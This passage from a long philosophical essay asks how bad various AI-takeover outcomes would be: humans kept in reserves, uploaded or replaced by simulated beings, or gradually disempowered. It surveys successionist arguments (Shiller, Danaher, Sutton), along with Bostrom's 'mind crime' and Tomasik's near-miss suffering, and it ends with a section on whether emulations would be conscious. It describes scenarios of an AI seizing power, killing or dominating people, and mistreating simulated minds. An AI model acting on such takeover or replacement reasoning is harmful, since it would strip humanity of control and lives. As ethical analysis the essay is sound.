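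Anyone unsure why they object to case D (bred creatures) can compare it with the reserve. If the reserve seems nearly as bad, they object mostly to the loss of humanity's future, but if it seems far better, they care more about what happens to actual human beings. The comparison also affects how one ranks disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a large, healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while a disaster that killed a huge number of people could leave the survivors a way to recover. Someone who cared only about the long-term future would prefer the deadlier disaster, which most people would find very hard to accept.

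### Losing control by small steps

People could end up in something like the reserve without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, observes that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and pay for labour takes about 60 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even totalitarian ones need people to staff their security forces. If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that kept relying on people would lose out to those that didn't. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have much less bargaining power.

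Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and so can give less attention to their citizens. The obvious remedy of taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income might make matters worse, because people would then rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the absolute kind, people struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them. In the relative kind, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into calculations that no human understands or has any use for. They regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential.

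*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If a crisis stopped that progress early enough, people might regain their influence. This is a reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would run its course, but it doesn't affect how bad the result would be if it did.

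### A billionth or a trillionth of the universe

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the question of whether humanity survives from the question of how good its future is if it does. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure how good a future is on a scale where extinction without a valuable successor is 0 and the best future humanity could reach if things went exceptionally well is 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

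Their figures for the reachable universe are 20 billion galaxies and about 10²² stars. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass only about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Using that estimate would divide the star counts below by five.

Suppose an AI leaves a billionth of these resources to human-like beings, which would give them 20 galaxies, or 10 trillion stars. A trillionth, roughly what Greenblatt guessed it would take to keep people as emulations, would be a fiftieth of a galaxy, or 10 billion stars. Suppose also that the beings use their share as well as anyone could, and that the AI does nothing of value with the rest.

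If value is proportional to resources, a future in which beings have a billionth of the universe is a thousand times as valuable as one in which they have a trillionth, but both lose almost all the possible value. A guaranteed billionth is worth no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. By this measure, replacing humanity with happy emulations is barely better than extinction.

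If value levels off at about the scale of one solar system, a simple formula for the value of *n* star systems is *n*/(*n* + 1). One system has a value of 0.5, ten have a value of about 0.91, and further systems add very little. A trillionth of the universe falls short of the maximum value by only one part in 10 billion, and a billionth falls short by even less. Hardly any value is lost, even though the AI has taken at least 99.9999999 per cent of the stars.

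The third valuation counts only the interests of the roughly eight billion people now alive. Even a trillionth of the universe is more than one star for each of them, so whether they receive the share matters far more than its size. They lose little materially if the AI leaves them in a comfortable reserve, but they lose everything if it kills them and gives the same share to bred creatures or new simulated people. The newcomers' happiness does not offset this loss. If the AI uploads people without their consent, what they lose depends on whether an emulation is the original person and on how the AI treats it.

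| Valuation | Value of a billionth | Value of a trillionth | Does it matter whether the beings are the people now alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to resources | 0.000000001 | 0.000000000001 | No |
| Levels off at about one solar system | 0.9999999999999 | 0.9999999999 | No |
| Only people now alive count | Depends on who receives it | Depends on who receives it | Yes, it decides the verdict |

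The facts are the same in every row, so people who agree completely about what an AI would do could still disagree about whether it had caused a catastrophe.

All three valuations have awkward consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. Someone who thinks value is proportional to resources must prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of this utopia. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the valuation. Counting only people now alive avoids this conclusion, but it implies that a disaster two centuries from now would not matter.

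A valuation that levels off is harder to defend than it looks. The limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes. If it applied to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, humanity's part of the total would be so small that its value would in practice be proportional to resources again. How suffering is counted also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to add up good and bad things separately. If the same formula applies to the bad things, one star system full of misery subtracts 0.5, however many happy systems there are. In case B, the AI could halve the value of the trillionth share by mistreating the emulations around one of its 10 billion stars.

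The proportional valuation can also mislead readers about what life in such a future would be like. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren or hollow. Even without any harm or pain, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

People might have wasted most of the universe themselves, so the best possible future is an unfair standard for judging what an AI took from them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the risk with a model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is about 0.03. A future can do well in most respects and still lose most of its value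 through one serious flaw. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be, though the essay's arguments have since changed his views considerably. Even if 1 per cent were right, a billionth of the universe would be only a ten-millionth of what people could have expected to achieve on their own.

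The argument also depends on the AI wasting what it takes. Greaves notes that a takeover by an AI without feelings need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity died out, provided the AI then created large numbers of beings with good lives. Someone who objects to case D or E only because of lost value would therefore have to withdraw the objection if the AI filled the galaxies with such beings.

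### Being at another's mercy

Another objection applies however many stars anyone receives. Philip Pettit, a philosopher who helped revive the republican idea of freedom, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as they please, but only while the master remains kind. Pettit later illustrated domination with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald indulges his wife Nora but could restrict her whenever he chose.

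Case B would be extreme domination, because the AI could pause, copy or edit its emulations whenever it liked. The inhabitants of the reserve would also be dominated, however comfortable they were. Gradual disempowerment is a less clear case, because Pettit thinks that only agents can dominate, and people who lost their influence through competition between companies and states might have no single master.

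Domination and lost value can occur separately. If an AI let people settle the whole universe and fill it with excellent lives, but could take everything back tomorrow, everyone would live under domination even though nothing of value had yet been lost.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a case close to the reverse, in which a group of kind, law-abiding people mainly want to make paperclips. They become the most powerful group in society through fair trade and hard work, and eventually turn most of the future's resources into paperclips. Everyone else keeps their rights and has far more space than anyone has today. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste of potential. But he thinks it is very different from killing people and taking their property, partly because distant galaxies are not ours in any meaningful sense. If the law really bound the paperclip makers, the others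 would not be at their mercy either.

Pettit's account explains why good treatment would not be enough, but it doesn't establish that domination would be as bad as extinction. Many people who lived under masters wanted very much to go on living. The account may also be too broad. If an AI were far more capable than all of humanity, perhaps no law or institution could restrain it against its will, and people would be at its mercy even if it wanted exactly what they wanted. A defender of Pettit could accept this and conclude that nobody should build such a system. Someone who thought a reliably benevolent AI would be good to have would need to explain why its character was enough protection when a master's kindness was not.

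### Self-governing uploads and ordinary powerlessness

One objection to this view is that consenting uploads who govern themselves have not lost control of anything. That depends on how far their control extends. Sienicki and Sienicki judge control by the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. Uploads who owned their computers, secured their own energy and could expand beyond their first home would pass this test, and case A would then not be a catastrophe on this view.

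But if the AI owned the computers, the uploads' parliament could make real decisions, but only within limits that the AI could change. A binding guarantee that the uploads could keep their present hardware would protect them from domination without giving them any more of the universe, so how much they had lost would again depend on the value placed on the rest of it. Even independence from the AI would not guarantee everyone a say. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of digitized brains left to themselves, the first few to master the environment rule the others permanently.

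Another objection is that most people alive today have no say over the long-term future. One vote rarely decides a national election, and billions of people live under governments they cannot remove. But on Kulveit and colleagues' account of dependence, rulers need the cooperation of large numbers of people, who can strike, refuse orders or revolt, so populations have influence together that their members lack individually. Even past regimes that carried out atrocities relied on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An AI that needed nobody would not face that limit. People who lack a say today may also gain one later, as many have before, whereas permanent disempowerment would rule this out for all their descendants.

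The objection still has some force for anyone who counts only the interests of people now alive. A farmer under a secure dictatorship has almost no political influence to lose. If an AI replaced the dictator, left the farm alone and cured the farmer's illnesses, the farmer might reasonably consider the change an improvement.

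## The view that something worth having would remain

The farmer in that example compares life after the takeover with life before it, while people who mourn humanity's lost future compare the outcome with the best humanity could have achieved. One could also compare it with an empty planet. On this view, if an AI could have left nothing behind but instead left a society of people who fall in love, argue and write music, the outcome is a partial success, because something good exists that might not have existed.

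Some people who build AI reason like this. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he thought it "much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He was talking about living humans, so extending his reasoning to emulations and new simulated people requires an argument that their lives would matter as much as ours.

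### Beings who differ from us in no relevant way

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that some possible AIs would deserve moral consideration similar to what humans deserve. They reason that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why, and that there could be AIs that do not differ from humans in any relevant respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza have in mind AIs that reason roughly as people do and have a human-like capacity for joy and suffering.

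Much depends on which differences between beings matter morally. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties matter directly, and that a being's body or material matters only through its effect on these. They also argue that nobody loses any rights when a surgeon replaces a damaged part of their brain with an artificial part that contributes identically to their psychology. If surgeons could repeat the operation until no natural part remained, the resulting artificial being would have the same rights as the original person.

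One objection is that a being who can be backed up or duplicated has less to lose. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that some AIs could be as unique and fragile as humans, but they accept that copying might matter for the others. If a being splits into five and one of them dies ten minutes later, that seems less tragic than the death of a being who never split. Long life could have the opposite effect. If an eighty-year-old woman with ten years left had an artificial twin with a thousand years left, the twin's death would arguably be worse than hers.

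The people in cases A (consenting uploads), B (uploads without consent) and E (new simulated people) would meet this standard if they are conscious, which some philosophers doubt. Simulations without experiences would not meet it. Bred creatures differ from humans psychologically, so the principle leaves open how much consideration they deserve.

Schwitzgebel and Garza add that creators owe their creatures more than they owe strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. On this view, an AI that made new simulated people would have special duties towards them. It could not excuse neglecting them by pointing out that they would otherwise never have existed.

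### Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

The principle protects beings once they exist, but it gives nobody a reason to create them, let alone to end the human species to make room for them. The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks there is such a reason, and his paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
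2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the defects that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If a comparatively small sacrifice now would make later lives much better, people should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and artificial creatures could get more well-being out of them than humans can.
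5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the change would cost the people alive at the time comparatively little.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction and devote its resources to them. He calls this the good and decent thing to do but leaves open whether it is a duty. He would not bar anyone from having children.

Most of Shiller's philosophical argument defends the claim about future generations. Many people agree that it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own profit. Yet a different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have children, so the people who suffered from the heat would not have existed without our decision, and we would not have made them worse off. Shiller infers that the wrong must be choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, he sees no good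 reason why we should only avoid harm, because someone who declines to improve the future also chooses less well-being over more.

One could object that we must not leave our successors a ruined planet but may leave them a decent one, even if some other population could enjoy it more. Shiller replies that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future. If benefits to later generations had no weight, those harms might rule out even policies that did far more good. This shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms.

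Shiller answers three other objections. The first is that imperfections give human lives depth. He replies that designers could include whichever imperfections help, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right ones. We do not teach children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He answers that building new minds will probably be easier than repairing old ones, and that human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space. The third is that humanity adds variety to the world. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied still, and that a small community of humans could remain to preserve diversity. Keeping such a community would satisfy someone who valued the species the way people value pandas, but it would hardly satisfy someone who objected to losing humanity's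 future.

The claim that we would lose little by going extinct is harder to accept. If Scheffler is right that people depend on those who will come after them, the last generations might lose much of what made their lives worthwhile. Shiller expects the last humans to have company in each other and in their artificial progeny. He treats the wish that there always be humans as an understandable attachment without a weighty justification. But people can lose a lot by giving up an attachment, whether or not anyone can justify it, and his principle requires only comparatively small sacrifices.

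### Artificial offspring and the meaning of present lives

Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* can be read as an answer to this difficulty, because he uses Scheffler's idea to argue for artificial successors. He argues that the "collective afterlife", the lives that go on after our own deaths, is an important source of meaning in our lives now, and that we have reason to pursue projects that make such sources more secure. He then claims that artificial offspring are more likely than biological children to secure a collective afterlife, and concludes that we have reason to create them.

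To make his argument, Danaher has to change Scheffler's view, which concerned human successors. Danaher requires only "human-like beings" who live in conditions roughly like ours. They should perceive the world much as we do, care about similar things and pursue similar plans. They should also be much less vulnerable to disease and infirmity, which is why he thinks they might keep the chain of generations going for longer than humans could. Danaher admits that he relies on the reader sharing Scheffler's intuitions, so a reader who would take no comfort in such successors has no reason to accept his conclusion.

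Humans need not build their artificial offspring themselves. Danaher's main example is an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android Data makes a daughter, Lal. Because a human built Data, Lal counts as artificial in Danaher's sense. New simulated people made by a human-built AI could therefore count as our artificial offspring, provided they shared enough of our values.

Danaher insists that the reason for creating successors lies in what they do for us. Whether future lives go well also matters, he says, but his argument does not rest on it. This limits what the argument can show about a takeover, because people may find meaning in preparing for successors, but those whom an AI kills without warning have no such project. Danaher favours a version on which the successors must actually exist, so a murdered composer's work might keep some of its meaning if simulated people later listened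 to it. That would be a small consolation, and it would not give the AI a reason to kill the composer.

### Emulated successors in Moravec and Hanson

Shiller and Danaher imagine minds that people design. Hans Moravec and Robin Hanson give emulations a larger role, which makes it easier to accept that these minds would be humanity's heirs.

The roboticist Moravec expected in *Mind Children* (1988) that humanity's artificial progeny would displace it and create a "postbiological" world. He saw this as the latest stage in a long shift from genes to culture. Children inherit their bodies through genes, but they learn languages, crafts and sciences from other people, and machines could learn these too. He therefore considered robots humanity's heirs even if nobody had scanned a brain to make them.

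For people who wanted to go along, Moravec described a gradual replacement of the brain by a robot surgeon while the patient stays awake. He believed the patient would survive because he thought of a person as a pattern. But he also thought uploaded minds would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to keep up with their competitors, until each had become a completely different being. He expected the growth of knowledge and culture to endure, though in the long run this might preserve very little of any individual.

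Hanson, an economist, covers a much shorter period in more detail. *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts an economy of emulations, or "ems", most of them copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. Because anyone with the hardware could make another copy of a good worker, wages would fall close to the cost of running one, and ems would work most of the time. Many would be copies made for a single task, then ended or retired to a slower speed. Ordinary humans would live on the margins of this economy, mostly off investments.

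Hanson thinks nearly all of human psychology would survive at first. Ems would remember human childhoods, fall in love, gossip, worry about status and enjoy virtual luxuries after work. He expects employers to copy people who take well to this life, and thinks most ems would find it worth living. But the population would lose its variety, along with much of its leisure and its control over the pace of change. An em might wake up as one of a thousand copies and learn that it will end after an afternoon's work. The person whose brain was scanned may have agreed to this, but it is less clear that the copy has. Hanson's world therefore falls between cases A and B, even though no AI has seized power in it.

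### People in AI who welcome succession

Some prominent people in AI would go further and welcome successors to humanity. At a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the remark from the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks AI development should aim to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports on an invitation-only symposium he organised on the idea. One guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, objected that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella called him brave for attending.

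Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that he thinks humanity will inevitably be succeeded by AIs or by humans augmented with AI. He gave four reasons: humanity has no single body that could decide how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

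None of this shows that succession would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out badly. He is optimistic for other reasons. He sees understanding intelligence as a success for a project that humans have pursued for thousands of years. He also divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. He says people can choose to see these beings as offspring and be proud of them, or see them as alien and be horrified.

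Patel agreed with all four of Sutton's reasons but doubted that kinship should reassure anyone. Nazis were human too, and we would not want to hand power to a future generation of them. Patel suggested that we should at least try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton wondered whether any values are universal, but he said that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the most intelligent beings will gain power whatever anyone decides, because people who reject succession would then have to live with it anyway.

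In October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* records that in 2014 he had hoped humans were not just that. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to the new post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, a wish that Torres calls pro-extinctionist. But Musk didn't write that humans should die out, and his metaphor need not imply it, since a bootloader can remain in a computer long after it has done its job.

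Other proposals would not replace humanity. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through moral reflection, but only once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Nobody would have to die, though people might lose their say over the future.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander contrasts a galaxy of robots and cyborgs who have art, politics and philosophy with one that an unconscious machine has turned into paperclips. He could accept the first as "basically fine". He would want successors to be conscious, to exist as separate individuals, and to care about things like art and science for more than their usefulness. He doesn't expect AI to have these qualities by default.

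Even if it had them all, Alexander would still object to a violent replacement. He imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He thinks even Page would side with the humans, and that this would be no more prejudiced than Native Americans not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The aliens would violate rights to life, liberty and property, which also suggests they are less superior than they think.

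Another reply concerns why such ideas spread. Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that people can relieve the discomfort by coming to believe that replacement would not be a catastrophe. This might explain the view's popularity, and it is a good reason to be wary if we find the view attractive. But a belief held for comfort can still be true, so Shiller's premises still need an answer.

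### What the arguments cover

Shiller's argument applies most directly to case E, and only if the new simulated people have much better lives than humans do. It gives weaker support to case A. Uploads would escape bodily ageing, but an accurate emulation would keep the original person's jealousy and poor judgement, traits Shiller wants designers to leave out.

The argument doesn't support case D (bred creatures) as *AI 2027* imagines it unless someone can show that sitting in an office and approving of everything is a better life than ours. The case for hollow simulations (case F) is even weaker if they have no experiences, because they would then have no well-being, and running them would have no value by Shiller's own standard.

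The argument also does not justify a takeover. Shiller explicitly denies that it permits anyone to force the change on unwilling people or requires anyone to commit suicide. His principle covers only comparatively small sacrifices, and losing one's life is not one of them.

A person can be glad that something exists without approving of how it came about. A woman whose parents met in a refugee camp may be happy to be alive and still condemn the war that drove them there. Similarly, if an AI had already killed and scanned everyone, giving the emulations good lives might be better than deleting the scans. Someone who thought so could consider the emulations' society a partial success and still call the killing an atrocity.

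A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, cannot easily separate the value of the successors from the wrong of killing the people they replace. If the successors were happy and numerous enough, their lives could outweigh eight billion deaths. But the consequentialist would also have to consider the alternatives, and people left alone might have created equally happy successors without killing anybody.

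### If the successors' lives go badly

If simulated people matter as much as we do, then their suffering matters as much as ours. An outcome with enough suffering could be worse than an empty world. This objection to the idea of partial success accepts everything Schwitzgebel and Garza claim about moral status.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls one version of the danger "mind crime". He imagines an AI that studies human psychology by simulating trillions of minds in enough detail to be conscious. It might expose them to various conditions and destroy them once it had learned what it wanted, much as scientists kill laboratory animals. It might also mistreat simulated people to blackmail someone who cared about them. The AI would not need to hate anyone, and all the harm could happen inside its own computers, where no outside observer would see it. The robots in *AI 2027* store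 brain scans partly for study, so an AI that ran the scans as experimental subjects could commit mind crime against copies of the people it had killed.

The essayist Brian Tomasik, who gives priority to reducing suffering, has argued that an AI with almost the right values could be more dangerous than an indifferent one. An AI designed only to make paperclips has little reason to create minds that can feel, so it may leave a dead universe with relatively little suffering in it. An AI with values close to ours will probably create many such minds, and a small error in its values could then make their lives terrible. For example, an AI that had learned that people want to stay alive, but not that they sometimes want to stop living, might keep billions of emulations running in endless misery and count each extra year as a gain. Tomasik calls such outcomes near misses, and he thinks they mean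 that work to bring an AI's values closer to ours could sometimes make the future worse, unless it succeeds almost completely.

An error in the sign of a goal would be an extreme near miss. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI reported that they had accidentally reversed the reward while training a language model on human ratings. People had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. The model was harmless and they could fix the bug, so the incident is little evidence of how likely such a mistake would be in a far more capable system. But it shows why the content of a goal matters. An AI with a reversed paperclip goal would try to prevent paperclips, whereas one with a reversed goal of human happiness would try to make people miserable.

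The main counterargument is that an AI with only weak care for humans would have no reason to make them suffer. Suffering is a very specific thing to want, and most mistaken goals do not include it. Greenblatt's reasoning about resources also applies. If an AI cares enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on keeping people as emulations, it could probably spare the small extra effort to prevent severe pain, particularly since it controls their whole environment.

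This counterargument is persuasive if the AI cares about how people's lives go, but less so if it wants only that humans exist or behave in a certain way. Farmers did not want chickens to suffer, but they bred them too heavy to walk because they wanted cheap meat. An AI that wanted human approval might get more of it from frightened people than from happy ones. The counterargument also does not cover pain that is useful to the AI, as in the experiments and threats Bostrom describes. So weak care makes deliberate cruelty unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that the beings would have lives worth living.

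A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the AI leaves a trillionth of the universe's resources, or 10 billion stars, to simulated people, with 10 billion of them around each star, for a total of 10²⁰ people. Suppose also that a good human life has a value of 1, an empty world has a value of 0, and the values of good and bad lives can be added together.

| How the simulated people fare | Average per life | Total | Better than an empty world? |
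|---|---|---|---|
| All have mildly good lives (+0.1) | +0.1 | +10¹⁹ | Yes |
| All have mildly bad lives (−0.1) | −0.1 | −10¹⁹ | No |
| 99.9% have mildly good lives, 0.1% terrible ones (−10) | +0.0899 | About +9 × 10¹⁸ | Yes |
| 99% have mildly good lives, 1% terrible ones (−10) | −0.001 | −10¹⁷ | No |

The first two futures have the same population and technology, and might look alike from outside. They differ only in whether the average is positive or negative. If the AI left people a billionth of the universe instead of a trillionth, each total would be a thousand times larger, so the larger share would mean a thousand times as much harm wherever the average was negative.

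The last two rows also show that an outcome can be worse than an empty world even if almost everyone in it is content. In these figures, a terrible life counts as a hundred times as bad as a mildly good life is good. A reader who thought it only fifty times as bad would judge the last future slightly better than an empty world. A reader who thought no number of pleasant lives could make up for one life of torture would prefer an empty world to either of the last two futures.

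## Whether the simulated beings would be conscious

All of these totals depend on the simulated people having experiences. If they have none, nobody's life goes well or badly, and every total is zero. Case A (consenting uploads), case B (uploads without consent) and case E (new simulated people) would then contain no one. In case A, people would have uploaded one by one while their friends outside kept receiving cheerful messages from the uploads, and no one would be left after the last person uploaded.

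If the beings feel nothing, these three cases are not partial successes, but they are not worse than extinction either, since nobody is there to suffer. This assumes that a being without experiences cannot have a good or bad life, and most of the experts who took part in *Futures with Digital Minds* doubted that it could. The question of consciousness affects cases C (altered humans) and D (bred creatures) much less, because those beings have living brains.

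Whether a computer could have experiences depends largely on whether functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that what matters is the system's computation, so running the right program would be enough for consciousness.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) gives a well-known argument for this view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers describes a system's functional organization by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. He argues that two systems with the same organization have the same experiences, provided the description is detailed enough to determine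 everything they would say or do. He thinks a description of the neurons is probably enough for a brain.

The argument starts by supposing that he is wrong.

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has exactly the same organization as Chalmers's brain but no experiences.
2. In principle, surgeons could turn Chalmers into Robot by replacing his neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. His organization, and therefore his behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
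3. His experiences would have to disappear somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If they disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting it back could switch it on again. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like this.
5. If they disappeared gradually, there would be someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, with faded experiences. At a basketball game Joe might see pale pink and hear a distant rumble, yet he would exclaim about the bright red uniforms and complain about the noise.
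6. Joe would be conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. We know of no healthy person like this.
7. Since both possibilities are implausible, Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers also considers whether Robot might have different experiences from his own, such as seeing blue where he sees red. If so, replacing a tenth of the brain at a time would, at some step, change his experience enough to be noticeable. Surgeons could install the chips for that step as a backup circuit, with a switch. Flicking the switch would make the apple on his desk look blue instead of red, and then red again, yet he would notice no change even while paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe.

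John Searle, the philosopher best known for denying that programs can produce minds, imagined the replacement going differently. As the silicon spreads, you realise that you are going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that you couldn't have these horrified thoughts, because the remaining neurons work just as before and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did, so nothing in the system could correspond to the new belief "I can't see anything".

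That reply is convincing unless beliefs can be independent of what the brain does. A sceptic can more easily reject step 6. Our evidence that people are usually right about their own experiences comes only from people with brains made of neurons. Joe's organization would make him praise the red uniforms whatever he felt, so someone who already doubts that silicon can support experience has little reason to believe him.

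In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen avoids the conclusion by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it is holistic in a particular way. If consciousness is vague, the replacement could pass through stages at which the patient is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Chalmers himself offers the Fading Qualia Argument as a way of weighing plausibility, not as a proof.

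Chalmers also has to extend the argument from a brain full of chips to an ordinary computer, in which a limited number of processors update billions of simulated neurons in turn. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to each other, then having them take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person does everything. If the pattern of causes survives among the marks on paper, Chalmers thinks the experiences do too, although they would belong to the whole system and not to that one person. Many people find this absurd. He replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, which seems just as strange.

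### Biological naturalism

Searle held that consciousness is a biological process that brains cause, and that running a program could not cause it. In his best-known example, a man who speaks no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook, but he doesn't understand his answers. Searle also observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the usual reply that a simulated calculator really does add. These examples don't settle whether consciousness is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, or like addition, which a simulation can perform.

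The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism in more detail in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He defines it as the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He thinks a conscious artefact may have to be much more like a living thing than a digital computer is. He doesn't claim that such an artefact is impossible, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon.

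Seth's central claim in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* is that brains do not divide into software and hardware. He points out that a neuron constantly maintains and rebuilds itself, and that this work is mixed up with its signalling. The neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of their own metabolism. To replace such a neuron exactly, a chip would need a metabolism too. Seth concludes that the replacement argument fails at the first step, because no silicon part could do precisely what a neuron does.

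Chalmers had anticipated this objection. His principle covers only systems that share a brain's organization, so if silicon cannot share it, the principle isn't refuted but doesn't apply to silicon. Anyone considering an upload would still need to know whether the actual machine would be conscious. A functionalist could add that an exact copy may be unnecessary, since the molecules in a living brain change from moment to moment and people don't seem to lose their experiences as a result. Experiments would then have to determine which details an emulation can safely leave out.

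Seth also argues that brains and computations depend on time differently. In a computation only the order of the steps matters, so a million years could pass between two steps and the computation would be the same. Brains work in continuous time, and experience seems to flow. In case B, the AI might pause an emulation for centuries or run it very slowly. A functionalist would expect the emulated person not to notice, while Seth would doubt that the emulation was conscious at all.

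In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner considers biological naturalism indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If engineers could build those properties into a machine, uploads could be conscious on suitable hardware even if Seth is right about ordinary computers.

### Integrated information theory

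The type of hardware matters even more in integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. The theory measures consciousness by a quantity called phi, which is roughly how much a physical system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. If you could cut a system in two without changing how it affects itself, its phi would be zero.

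Phi, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, depends on the physical connections in a machine, not on the program it runs. A neuron in the cortex typically connects to thousands of others, while a transistor in a conventional processor directly affects only a few. Tononi and Christof Koch therefore argued in 2015 that a conventional computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain would have almost no consciousness, even if it behaved exactly like the person.

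The theory doesn't require living tissue for consciousness. A machine with a physical unit for every neuron and a physical link for every connection could, in principle, have as much phi as a brain. The inhabitants of a simulated society could then be conscious on one kind of machine but not on another, although they would say the same things on both. People in case A could insist on the right hardware if they knew about the problem in time, but the victims in case B would have to accept whatever hardware the AI chose.

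Functionalists object that the theory separates consciousness from thought and behaviour in the way that made Joe implausible, but its defenders accept the separation. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, by the theory's own formula, a large, regular grid of simple logic gates that did nothing intelligent could have a higher phi than a person. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which many people took as a reason to reject the theory. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, though other scientists who doubted it thought the label unfair.

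### Emulations and imitations

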